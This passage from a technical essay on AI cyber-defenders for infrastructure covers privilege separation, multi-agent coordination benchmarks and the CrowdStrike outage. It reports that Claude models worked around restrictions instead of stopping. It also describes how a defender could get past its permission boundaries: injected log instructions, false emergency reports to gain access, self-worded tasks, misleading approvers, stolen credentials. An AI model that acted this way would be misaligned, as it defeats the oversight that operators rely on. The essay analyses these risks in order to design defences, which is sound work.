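Noyan restricted whole agents, but an agent can also be divided into parts with different permissions. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers on the security of AI agents in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. They concluded that this separation makes agents less useful because it spreads their functions over isolated parts, but they gave no figure for the loss. How to divide an agent well and how its parts should communicate are still open problems. Most of the research has used simplified settings, and only two of the six open-source agents they examined separated privileges.

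The survey distinguishes horizontal separation, in which parts have equal authority over different territories, as in layouts B and C, from vertical separation, in which some parts have more authority than others. In a vertically separated power defender, one part would read logs, emails and network traffic but have no credentials for the grid. It would pass only a short form, with perhaps a device number and a type of threat, to a second part, which would operate the breakers and see only these forms. An instruction hidden in a log could then produce a false report but couldn't directly issue a command.

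The drawback is that any information the form has no place for gets lost. An odd remark in an engineer's email might be the best clue to an attack, but it would never reach the part with the power to respond. A region could combine both kinds of separation by splitting each of the four defenders in two, but this would add four more boundaries where information can get lost.

### Harmless permissions that combine

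Permission reviews tend to consider one permission at a time. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes how permissions that look safe separately can be dangerous together, and gives three patterns to look for. In the first, an AI can approve access to something and also influence the AI that will use that access. In the second, the AI that would use the access can influence the one that approves it. The third is a chain of influence that connects two areas the organisation meant to keep apart.

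The second pattern could easily arise from emergency access. Suppose the water defender has no access to the grid, but an approving AI can grant it temporary access after reading a shared incident log. The water defender can write in that log because its job includes reporting incidents. Each of these permissions is sensible, but together they let the water defender gain access to the grid by reporting a false emergency.

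Parisel also proposes a measure of how far an AI's authority stretches. The organisation draws its equipment as a tree, and the distance between two items is:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both items, counting the top as 0. F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. If the region is at the top, with services below it and sites below those, and F is 1, then two devices are 1/32 apart at the same site, 1/8 apart at different sites of the same service, and 1/2 apart in different services.

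An AI's reach is the largest distance between any two items it can access, either directly or through other AIs it might influence. One AI might influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The measure counts such a link only when the permissions on either side are far enough apart to pass a threshold the organisation sets.

With a threshold low enough to count links between services, a defender in layout B that never communicates with the others has a reach of 1/8. If the four defenders can send one another warnings, each one's reach rises to 1/2, the same as the guardian's. In layout C, influence can pass all the way round the ring even without messages, because neighbours share a service and each can write data that the next one reads.

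By this measure, defenders that cooperate are hardly partitioned at all. That is too pessimistic, because the measure treats any possible influence as full access to the other AI's permissions, whereas a well-designed power defender would check a warning before cutting anyone off. Parisel intends the method to find combinations that deserve review, and illustrates it with an invented company but does not test it on a real one. The method also has gaps that matter for infrastructure. It puts no distance between reading a device's settings and deleting them, because both count as the same place in the tree, and it leaves out physical safety, so it would not account for a blackout stopping the pumps.

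Restricted permissions still leave the danger of a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A hijacked telecoms defender could send a false warning that a substation is infected, and the power defender might isolate the substation using its own valid credentials, so the gateway would detect nothing wrong. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access are limiting the combined effects of permitted actions and enforcing permissions while the agent is running.

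Parkinson and colleagues propose one such limit, based on an existing rule for agents. During one session, an agent may have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. Extra permissions use up a budget, and each uses more of it as the agent gets closer to having all three. The amount is multiplied by 1.5 for an agent that has one of the three and by 3 for an agent that has two. The issuer always refuses the third. The count doesn't go down when a permission expires, because the agent may remember what it read.

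This proposal has no experimental results, and it would be awkward to apply to defenders. A power defender needs all three, because it has to examine traffic that attackers may have written, know the grid's layout and operate breakers. A region that adopted the rule would have to split the job between a reader and an actor, and would lose information as described above.

### More defenders, more ways in

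Each added defender gives attackers another system to break into, but how much this matters depends on their goal. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) analysed this in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, using the example of a controller that drives an electric motor. Three separate channels carry encrypted sensor readings and commands between the motor and the controller, and the equipment follows any two channels that agree. An attacker who taps the cables must break two channels to issue false commands but only one to read the encrypted data.

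The researchers first considered an attacker who tries one encryption key after another and has time to try a share τ of all possible keys. The chance of finding one channel's key is τ. If the channels have different keys, the attacker does best by finishing one channel before starting on the next, and the chance of finding two keys is about τ²/2. An attacker who can try 10% of the keys therefore has a 10% chance of reading the data and a 0.5% chance of forging commands. If every channel had the same key, both chances would be 10%. Using different keys makes forgery much harder without making the secrets easier to read, because the attacker can try only a fixed number of keys in total.

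The result changes if the encryption product may have a hidden flaw that attackers know about. Suppose the designer picks from a large market in which 10% of products have such a flaw.

| Products in the three channels | Attacker can read secrets | Attacker can issue false commands |
|---|---|---|
| One product in all three | 10% | 10% |
| Two products, one of them used twice | 19% | 10% |
| Three products | 27% | 2.8% |

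Using two products is worse than using one, since it exposes more secrets and does nothing to prevent false commands. Using three cuts the risk of false commands by more than two-thirds but nearly triples the risk to secrets. In this example, three products are worth using if false commands would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as leaked data. If only seven products were available and three were flawed, false commands would have to do more than eight times as much harm as leaked data. If half or more of the products were flawed, diversity would never help.

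Gashi and colleagues expected sabotage to be a greater danger than leaked data for many systems of this kind, and it surely is for a power grid. Leaks still matter, because an attacker who can read a system's data can plan a better attack.

The same reasoning applies to layout C, with makers in place of encryption products. As with a rogue defender, the agreement rule determines whether an attacker must compromise one defender or both to force a blackout or block a response. Under either rule, compromising one is enough to read the service's data. Suppose each maker independently has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw. Adding a second defender then raises the chance that someone can read a service's data from 10% to 19%. If both must agree, the second defender also lowers the chance of a forged command from 10% to 1%, though shared flaws would weaken that protection.

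### Boundaries against the defenders themselves

Saltzer and Schroeder had little confidence that access boundaries would work as designed. Every attempt they knew of to break into a general-purpose system had shown that users could write programs to get unauthorised access. Even systems built with security as an important goal had flaws that let people past the intended limits. Such flaws don't show up in normal use, because normal users don't look for them. Designers have to close every route to unauthorised access, and it is hard to prove that they have.

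A defender is unusually dangerous to keep behind a permission boundary because its makers train it to find flaws in such boundaries. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of the strongest AI models had broken through a hardened simulated company network without human help, though nobody was defending the network. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

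Boundaries made of complicated software, such as the isolation between programs on a shared computer or a firewall with thousands of rules, depend most on the defender being less capable than their designers. They hold only if the designers find the flaws before the defender does. A capable defender may be able to get past AI monitors and human approvers in a different way, by misleading them.

Noyan argues that the task predictor is an exception because it judges the user's request, not the agent's behaviour, and so can stay small while the agent becomes more capable. This is plausible if a person writes the request. But defenders will often have to create their own tasks from what they observe, and a capable defender with bad aims could word a task to get itself extra permissions.

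Withholding credentials is a stronger restriction. Noyan points out that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't there, and this holds however clever the agent is. But the agent might steal one from another system, find a flaw in the issuer or break the encryption. Gashi and colleagues warned that the longer an encryption method stays in service, the more likely someone is to find a weakness, and infrastructure equipment often stays in service for decades. A small issuer and keys that engineers can replace would make the restriction depend less on the limits of the defender's abilities, but wouldn't remove that dependence.

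Physical boundaries depend less than any other kind on whether the defender can outsmart the people who built them. However good a defender is at finding software flaws, it can't send data back through a fibre that has only a receiver at its end, and a mechanical relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the control computer does. Physical boundaries fail for more ordinary reasons, such as someone forgetting to disconnect a maintenance modem or the defender persuading an engineer to plug in a cable.

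Even a perfect physical boundary leaves the power defender in control of the breakers, because it can't do its job without them. The region can still limit the damage the defender can do with them. For example, hospital staff could have hand-started generators with no network connection through which any defender could turn them off.

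## What AI teams lose when each member sees only part

If the power defender has no access to the hospitals' systems, it can't see what happens there. Suppose an attacker steals the accounts of four maintenance contractors and books an ordinary job with each service for the same night, from 2:00 to 2:40. One contractor will take the hospitals' backup generators offline for servicing, another will drain the water works' storage tanks for cleaning, and a third will restart the routers that connect the substations to the grid's control room. The fourth will switch off one of the two main power lines for repairs, and at 2:10 the attacker will trip the other. Each of the four jobs has a valid booking and breaks no rule.

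Overlapping jobs aren't suspicious in themselves. If each service independently has a job like this on one night in ten, two particular services will both have one on the same night three or four times a year, so a defender in layout C, which sees two services, can't treat every such night as an attack. All four services will have one on the same night by chance only about once in 27 years, but no defender in layout B or C sees all four.

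One defender could expose the attack by reporting that the hospitals' generators will be off from 2:00 to 2:40. But that defender has thousands of equally ordinary facts, and only the other services' data shows why this one matters. If the defenders share only what looks suspicious, they will share nothing. Sharing everything would recreate the guardian's view of the region and add more routes for attackers and for collusion. The defenders also need to exchange the right facts early, because they have hours to postpone one of the jobs in the afternoon but only minutes after 2:10.

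### Splitting the data among agents

Researchers can measure how much performance a team loses to coordination by comparing one AI agent that has all the information for a task with several agents that have the same information divided among them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SILO-BENCH*, using 30 computing tasks and teams of 2 to 100 agents, all copies of one model. Each agent held an equal share of the data, could exchange messages with the others for up to 100 rounds, and had to submit the answer for the whole data set.

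In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. In the medium tasks, such as calculating running totals, each agent mainly needs data from its neighbours. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other. The results below are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Tasks | Success, one agent with all the data | Success, two agents | Loss with two agents | Loss with five agents |
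|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 97% | 82% | 15% | 30% |
| Middle | 90% | 62% | 31% | 33% |
| Hardest | 80% | 41% | 49% | 70% |

The amount of data grew with the team, so the losses for five agents come from a separate comparison with one agent. The exact figures need some caution because the two-agent success rates in this table average 62%, while elsewhere the paper gives the same model only 34% with two agents, averaged over all the tasks. If the lower rate is right, two agents lost about 61% of one agent's success rate.

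Liu and colleagues concluded that the agents gathered the facts but failed to combine them. The agents tended to contact the right partners without being told to. When they had to find the largest number, for example, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent. Their answers were also often close. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, scored 88% on a measure that gives credit for near misses, but only 62% for exact answers.

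Their own breakdown of about 300 runs is more mixed. The most common fault, found in 37% of the runs, was that an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. A defender that makes this mistake decides whether to act before the crucial report arrives. In 30% of the runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 29% an agent received all the data and still got the answer wrong, for instance 619 instead of 620. Some runs had several of these faults.

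Planning helped a little. When DeepSeek's agents discussed strategy before exchanging data, their success rate rose from 40% to 47% on tasks of medium difficulty and from 12% to 18% on the hardest. A region's defenders could discuss strategy months before an attack.

### Knowing which facts to report

The agents in these tests knew that all of their data mattered, whereas a defender has to work out which booking is worth mentioning. In October 2026, *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues) tested this harder problem with eight models and real legal, financial, medical and software material. For each problem, it identified a set of facts that together settle the answer but no longer do so if any one is left out.

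When each agent on a team received one of these facts, the team succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model that had them all. When the agents had to find the facts in the source material themselves, success fell by another 19.9 points. Dividing the job doesn't explain all of this, because a guardian would have to search its data too, and Park and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a single agent that searches everything. Still, a guardian that finds the generator booking can immediately check what else will happen at 2:00, while the hospitals' defender has no particular reason to ask about it.

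The best way to run the discussion also depended on who knew what. On the legal problems, Park and colleagues compared teams where each speaker chose the next with teams where everyone reported at once. The teams that chose speakers scored 3.9 points higher when the whole team already shared one of the facts, but 9.8 points lower when the team had an extra member with nothing relevant to report. A procedure that works well against an attack on all four services may therefore do badly against an attack on three. Having everyone report at once seems the safer default when nobody knows which services are involved.

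### Where conversations break down

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, looked more closely at what goes wrong between two agents. They designed 32 puzzles that one agent could solve when it had all the information, and tested eleven models from seven providers. Two copies of a model each received part of the puzzle and talked until one announced an answer or they reached 50 exchanges.

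On average, the pairs scored 28% lower than a single agent with all the information. They scored 44% lower on spatial puzzles such as mazes, 24% lower on questions about relationships, such as family trees, and 15% lower on puzzles with constraints, such as fitting meetings into people's calendars. At least 80% of the loss came from having to work with a partner, rather than from having to read two partial accounts. A single agent given both parts, in the same form the pair received them, kept at least 93% of its score.

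Sun and colleagues sorted the breakdowns into four stages. About two-thirds of failed conversations went wrong in at least two of them.

| Stage | What the agents should do | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | State only facts that one of them actually has | An agent swapped rows and columns when describing its map, and so reported walls that didn't exist |
| Querying | Ask for missing facts | Two agents took turns announcing clues and never asked each other for one |
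| Integration | Write out the combined picture before deciding | Two agents agreed on the first step through a maze and stopped there |
| Re-derivation | Recheck the partner's answer | An agent proposed a route through a wall on its own combined map, and ended the conversation in the same message |

The researchers then added four instructions, one for each stage. Agents had to give a source for every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and redo the partner's working before accepting it. This closed about 38% of the gap, with a plausible range of 24% to 52%. Conversations averaged 16 turns instead of 18 but contained 43% more text. Defenders could follow the same rules, and a log of their sourced claims would help people check what they did.

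The loss shrank steadily as models improved. The weakest models lost about half their score, while OpenAI's gpt-5 lost 6%, scoring 0.994 alone and 0.932 as a pair. On the puzzles with constraints, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 outscored one, as did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two strongest models tested, gpt-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably lose less on these puzzles. But a small loss in score can still mean a large increase in errors. Alone, gpt-5 fell 0.6% short of a perfect score, and as a pair it fell 6.8% short, about eleven times as much.

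### Pairs from different makers

Sun and colleagues also paired gpt-4.1-nano, a weak model, with each of three stronger ones. Two copies of the weak model scored 0.352.

| Stronger partner | Two copies of the stronger model | Mixed pair, weak model starts | Mixed pair, strong model starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.932 | 0.756 | 0.706 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.732 | 0.731 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.718 | 0.728 |

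Every mixed pair did worse than two copies of its stronger member, but better than the average of the two matched pairs. On some kinds of puzzle, partners in mixed pairs also asked each other more questions than partners in matched pairs did. For a region, this means a weak second defender can make a strong one less effective when they have to reason together, even if it would be a useful backup when either can act alone.

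The pairs did not include two strong models from different makers, the combination that matters most for layout C. Such models might interpret each other's messages less reliably, or they might catch more of each other's mistakes. The puzzles also deliberately allowed several ways of describing the same thing, such as counting a maze's rows from the top or the bottom. A region could remove much of the resulting confusion by giving all its defenders the same register of equipment names and the same clock.

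### How much loss layout C can absorb

In the earlier probability calculations, the guardian left at least one service unprotected against 1% of threats, and layout C did so for 0.13%. Layout C therefore keeps its advantage if it misses less than another 0.87% of threats. Suppose a share s of all threats shows up only in combined data, and the defenders miss a fraction L of those the guardian would have caught. Layout C then stays ahead if s × L is below 0.87%.

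| Fraction missed (L) | Basis | Largest share of such threats (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Two copies of gpt-5 on puzzles | 14% |
| 28% | The average pair on puzzles | 3.1% |
| 49% | Two copies of GPT-OSS-120B on the hardest computing tasks | 1.8% |
| 100% | Defenders that exchange nothing | 0.9% |

If the defenders work together as well as two copies of gpt-5 did, a single guardian becomes the better choice when more than about one threat in seven can be detected only by combining the defenders' data. With defenders like GPT-OSS-120B, the threshold is about one in fifty-five. Nobody knows what share of real attacks on a region would require combined data, and an attacker who knew how the region had divided its defences would choose such attacks more often.

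Puzzle scores are also only a rough guide to missed attacks, and could overstate or understate them. Most of the teams had no agreed procedure and no ordinary software to do the arithmetic, but a region could supply both. However, the agents knew that there was a puzzle to solve, and that their partner was honest and held the rest of the answer. Defenders at 1:55 in the morning don't know whether there is anything to solve. Their data may be incomplete or forged, and the attacker may be reading their messages. The tests also counted turns rather than minutes, so agents weren't penalized for thinking slowly.

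### Messages under time pressure

The number of rounds can give a rough idea of how long defenders would need. The successful runs that Liu and colleagues analysed took 8.3 rounds on average, and the failed ones 12.7. At two minutes a round, the time allowed for conferring in an earlier example, 8.3 rounds take almost 17 minutes, slightly longer than Booz Allen Hamilton's AI attackers needed in the laboratory. At 20 seconds a round, they take less than three minutes. To decide quickly, a team therefore needs both fast models and messages that let it reach a decision in a few rounds.

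Recommendations such as "isolate the substation" are short, but they leave out information the other defenders need. Suppose the power defender's data make it 70% likely that isolating a substation is right. The telecoms defender has evidence that lowers this to 55%. Given that evidence, other data held by the power defender lower it again, to 45%, so the defenders should leave the substation alone. They can reach this conclusion by exchanging probabilities. But if they exchange only recommendations, the telecoms defender also recommends isolation, because 55% is more than half. The power defender doesn't learn that the case for isolation has weakened, so they isolate the substation.

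These numbers come from a simple model by Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. They proved that in such a model, agents that exchange exact probabilities eventually pool everything they know, while agents that exchange recommendations may share only the first agent's first piece of evidence. With these numbers, agents that exchange recommendations make the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

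Probabilities help only if they are calibrated, meaning that events an agent calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. When Shi and colleagues had language models state probabilities in a maze task, the numbers were often no more useful than recommendations. Correcting them for the models' known biases consistently improved the results. A region has few real attacks to learn those biases from, so it would have to rely on drills. A correction based on drills may not hold for a new kind of attack.

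Defenders can save more time by agreeing on several steps at once. *GenCoord* (2026) tested pairs of agents in the game Minecraft that exchanged structured proposals about who would do what. When the agents planned several steps at a time, success on held-out tasks rose from 91.3% to 98.1%, and they had to make 32% fewer decisions. Similarly, the region's defenders could prepare an emergency sequence in advance and start it with a short signal.

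An attack may also cut the defenders off from one another, as the router restart partly does. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied copies of one model that had to choose compatible actions without communicating. In one game, both copies picked the same option, earning one of them 3 points and the other 2. Under the standard game-theory solution in which each player chooses at random, they would have averaged 1.2 points each. Copies can do this because they tend to reason alike, which is also why they share mistakes. Defenders from different makers would be less able to coordinate without communicating, so a region that wants design diversity needs a written plan for what each defender does when the links go down.

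### The coordinator as a new single point of failure

An obvious way to deal with the four bookings is to add a coordinator, an AI that collects reports from all the defenders and tells them what to do. The main evidence on whether this helps comes from an earlier and larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving each team about the same total computing budget as the single agent.

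How teams compared with a single agent depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 81% more often than a single agent, because one agent could search company filings while others examined the news and the business. On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team split the look-up, an unnecessary inventory check and the crafting among different agents and used up its budget on messages.

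Defenders can easily divide a search of four services' records for signs of an intruder, but switching a grid over is harder to divide because the steps must happen in the right order. A region could therefore let the defenders search in parallel but have a single defender carry out each emergency sequence, as far as its permissions allow.

| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Estimated error amplification |
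|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Separate agents, results merged unchecked | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that discuss as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus discussion | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column greatly overstates the benefit of a coordinator. It estimates, from the agents' written work, how much extra effort their coordination failures caused, and doesn't count failed tasks. Separate agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17.2 times. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as a single agent, and agents that discussed the task as equals did slightly better. Both kinds of team took nearly four times as many turns, which would be a serious drawback during an attack.

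These teams also had an easier problem than a region's defenders would. They divided the work, but every arrangement had the same tools, so no agent lacked permission to look something up. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that most comparisons of AI teams confuse the effects of how a team is organised and who has which information. They held the information constant in a test of five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 forecasting questions, and found no statistically significant difference between any two after correcting for the number of comparisons. A hundred questions may be too few to detect a modest difference, but the result fits the idea that defenders lose more from seeing only part of the region than from being organised badly.

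A coordinator addresses that loss because it sees reports from every service. But if it can also give the defenders orders, a hijacked or faulty coordinator could do harm in all four services, like the guardian in layout A. If it stopped working, the defenders would lose the combined view, perhaps without noticing, and miss the attacks they rely on it to detect.

The region could instead let the coordinator advise but not act. It would hold no credentials for any equipment, and each defender would decide whether to follow its warnings. This works well for attacks that leave some trace in each service, because a defender can check the warning against its own data. But the four bookings leave no such trace, so the power defender still finds a valid repair job and has to either trust the coordinator or ignore it. Always trusting the coordinator would give it nearly the same power as a commander,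 but defenders that always demand evidence from their own service will dismiss its warnings about the attacks the region added it to catch.

The coordinator could pass on evidence along with its conclusion. It could tell the power defender that the hospitals' generators will be off at 2:00, and the power defender could confirm this directly with the hospitals' defender. A hijacked coordinator would then have to deceive or control other defenders as well. The region could also limit what a defender may do on advice alone. Postponing a repair by a day could be allowed, since it does little harm, is easy to reverse, and would be enough to prevent this attack. Cutting off a substation should require confirmation because it does more harm and is harder to reverse. A hijacked coordinator could still do some damage by getting every repair postponed, but engineers would notice that within days.

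A second coordinator from another maker would protect against one of them going silent, but it would also give attackers a second place from which to read data on every service. Doing without a permanent coordinator avoids this, and the results for agents that discuss as equals suggest that the team needn't lose much performance. But the defenders shouldn't leave it to chance whether one of them takes charge. In Liu and colleagues' hardest tasks, runs in which one agent emerged as the leader never succeeded, while a third of the other runs did. They attribute this to leaders being overwhelmed by data, though the runs in which leaders emerged may also have been harder to begin with. A leader with three other agents on its team would have much less to read than one with 99.

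The coordinator may not need to be very capable, either. In Kim and colleagues' tests of mixed teams, strong agents under a weak coordinator did better than weak agents under a strong one. An ordinary program might be enough for attacks that people can anticipate. The CAGE Challenge 4, a contest in which several software agents each defend one of five sections of a computer network, offers similar evidence. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the best entry with a learned strategy came fifth, behind entries that relied on hand-written rules.

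A program that reads four maintenance calendars and raises an alarm when more than two critical jobs overlap would have caught the 2:00 attack the afternoon before. People could inspect every line of it, and it would need access only to the calendars and no control of any equipment. An attacker who knew about the rule could get around it without making a booking, for example by delaying a fuel delivery to the hospitals' generators.

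## Security software with deep access: the CrowdStrike outage and after

Ordinary security software already involves a trade-off between having wide access and limiting the damage it can do. Organisations install it on every computer, give it almost total control and let its maker update it remotely. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to one such product, CrowdStrike's Falcon, crashed more than eight million Windows machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Falcon includes some machine learning, but the fault was in a conventional part that compares activity on the computer with a list of patterns.

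### Why security software runs in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory, manages the hardware and controls every running program. Ordinary programs, such as web browsers, run outside it in "user mode" and have to go through the kernel to get memory or use hardware. If a browser crashes, the kernel cleans up after it and the rest of the computer keeps running. If a serious error occurs in code running inside the kernel, Windows halts the whole machine.

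Security companies accept this risk because of what their products can do in the kernel. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a driver running in the kernel can watch programs start and files change across the whole system. It can also block a malicious program directly, and it loads early enough to catch malware that starts before any user-mode program.

### The faulty update

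Falcon receives two kinds of update. New versions of the program go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of patterns that describe suspicious behaviour. It treats these files as configuration data rather than code, and certification covers only the ones that exist when a version is certified.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of pattern to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. Each pattern had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months, because every pattern had a wildcard ("match anything") in the 21st field, so Falcon never read the missing value. On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value there. Falcon read past the end of its 20-item list and reached an invalid memory address,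 which crashed Windows because Falcon was running in the kernel.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch. The tools that built the program did not compare the two numbers. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and CrowdStrike's stress test also used a pattern designed to match any value. The program that validates new pattern files was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. Earlier patterns then worked on customers' machines, which seemed to confirm that there was no problem. These checks were separate, but they all missed the mismatch because none of them made Falcon look for the 21st value, and more tests with wildcards would have added almost nothing.

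### Why recovery took days

CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27. By then many machines were restarting endlessly or stuck in recovery mode, and could not download the corrected file. Technicians had to start each one in a stripped-down mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed that machine's recovery key. Falcon starts early so that it can act before malware does, which meant the fault could crash the machine before a repair arrived.

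By the afternoon of 29 July, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows machines online as before it, a difference within the normal weekly variation. The outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

### Depth of access and breadth of use

The failure was severe on each machine because Falcon had such deep access. The same fault in user mode would probably have stopped only Falcon. The computers would have been unprotected for a while, which attackers could have exploited, but hospitals and airlines could have kept using them. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET also told CIO Dive that the severity would probably have been very different.

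The outage was worldwide because Falcon was so widely used. The airlines, banks and hospitals affected had each bought it for their own reasons, and nobody had decided that they should all rely on one product. A buyer naturally compares how well products would protect its own machines, and has little reason to consider how many other organizations' machines would fail at the same time.

The number of machines a faulty update reaches also depends on timing. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release pattern files in stages, starting with a small group of machines. If it had sent the faulty file to only 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But a staged release makes the other 99% wait for a pattern that might stop an attack already under way.

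A staged release also works best against faults that show up quickly. The CrowdStrike fault appeared the next time Windows reported a message between programs. An updated AI defender that misjudges one rare kind of attack could pass through every stage without anyone noticing the error.

### Microsoft's platform outside the kernel

Microsoft met with security companies in September 2024 and announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative two months later. The initiative addresses breadth, depth and slow recovery separately. To limit breadth, it requires partner companies to release updates gradually and monitor the effects, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). To reduce depth, Microsoft built the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products watch and block activity from user mode.

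To speed up recovery, Microsoft added a feature that automatically downloads a repair to a machine that can't start. It is on by default for home computers, but Microsoft says an administrator has to turn it on in the Pro and Enterprise editions. Many of the organisations most exposed to another outage will therefore have it only if they choose to.

The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists eight companies that will use it, including Microsoft itself. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products before the end of the year, and the others, including CrowdStrike, in the first half of 2027. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the move as partial. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" its customers have, which suggests that Falcon will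 keep its driver.

The platform still relies on kernel code, but that code is Microsoft's. DbgMan (2026), in *WESP*, reverse-engineered the software and found a driver with no detection rules of its own. Security products upload rules, and the driver applies them, for example by blocking a program from starting. Detection logic, which security companies change often and which is the kind of logic that was faulty in Falcon, can therefore stay outside the kernel.

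But products that look diverse to a buyer will now share an important component. Until now, a fault in CrowdStrike's driver could crash computers with Falcon while those with Sophos kept running. A fault in Microsoft's driver could affect both. All of these products already depended on Windows, but the platform adds to that shared dependence.

A product can also do harm through the platform without crashing the kernel. If it uploads a rule that blocks a program Windows needs, the driver may well enforce the rule. Microsoft has included recovery mechanisms for rules that cause problems at startup.

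### What a product loses outside the kernel

Before the platform's release, CIO Dive asked vendors and Windows experts what security products would lose by leaving the kernel. One loss is the ability to stop a program before it does anything. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows internals, explained that a kernel driver can examine a new process and end it immediately. A user-mode program is notified of the process only afterwards, when a short-lived attack may already be over.

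Microsoft's driver solves much of this problem for attacks that a rule can describe in advance. If a case needs fresh analysis, something has to pause the process until the analysis is done. Sophos says its existing software does this with a kernel driver, which suspends an activity until a separate service returns a decision.

However, waiting for decisions can slow a computer down. Suppose a program opens 200 files when it starts. If each check takes 5 milliseconds, the program starts a second late. If an AI model takes half a second to judge each file, it starts 100 seconds late. An AI defender would have to judge only a few suspicious cases itself and leave the rest to fast rules, which it could help write.

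Security software in user mode is also much more limited in monitoring the whole system, Jeff Tang, an independent Windows security expert, told CIO Dive. The platform's first release covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which tracks resources that programs use). DbgMan counted 45 types of event that the driver can report, which is fairly broad coverage, but Microsoft now decides what to include. A company that wants to detect a new attack from some other event must wait for Microsoft to add that event or keep its own driver.

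Tampering is another concern. Tang pointed out that in user mode, a security product has the same standing as the malware it is meant to stop, so each can try to shut down the other. Ransomware attackers already use programs called "EDR killers" to disable security software. Windows offers some protection. Sophos runs its services with a protected status that prevents anyone from ending them through the normal user interface, and DbgMan found that the platform checks for this status before it lets a product control the driver.

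The last loss is speed, because user-mode programs take longer to reach the system's functions. Anscombe worried that customers whose computers slowed down would start turning protections off. A small delay could then leave a machine with less protection than either design was meant to provide.

For these reasons, Yosifovich thought it almost impossible to move security software completely out of the kernel without major re-engineering or weaker products. Anscombe expected some software to stay in the kernel and some to move out, possibly within the same product. Developers may move the simpler functions first.

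The safety gain depends on which functions move out of the kernel. If a company moves its reporting tools but keeps the code that reads new patterns in the kernel, its product could still crash the machines it runs on, as Falcon did. If it moves the pattern reader out and leaves a driver that rarely changes, a fault like the one in July 2024 should stop only the product, not the whole machine.

### Tests of several antivirus engines together

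Organisations can also reduce their dependence on one product by using several. Security guidance commonly recommends this, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues noted in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that evidence that it works is rare. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, by Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009), provides one of the few measurements.

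The researchers used 1,599 pieces of malware that decoy computers had collected between February and August 2008. They sent each sample to 32 antivirus engines every day for about a month through the VirusTotal website. For each engine, they calculated the share of daily checks in which it missed the malware. They did the same for all 496 possible pairs of engines, counting a miss only if both engines missed.

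| Share of checks missed | Single engines | Pairs, either may raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91 |
| Under 0.1% | 3 | 154 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 13 | 200 |
| 1% to 10% | 10 | 37 |
| Over 10% | 6 | 14 |

About a third of the pairs did better than the best single engine, which missed 0.027% of its checks. There was little room to improve on that engine, since it only ever missed one of the samples. At most 31 of the 91 pairs that missed nothing can have included it, so at least 60 consisted of two engines that were each worse than the best one.

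The gains depended heavily on which engines were paired. Gashi and colleagues identified 14 strong engines, which missed less than 0.6%, and six weak ones, which missed between 23% and 98%. About half of the pairs of strong engines caught everything, compared with 13% of the pairs with one strong and one weak engine. Of the 15 pairs of weak engines, 14 still missed more than a tenth. In some pairs, the weaker engine caught nothing that the stronger one missed.

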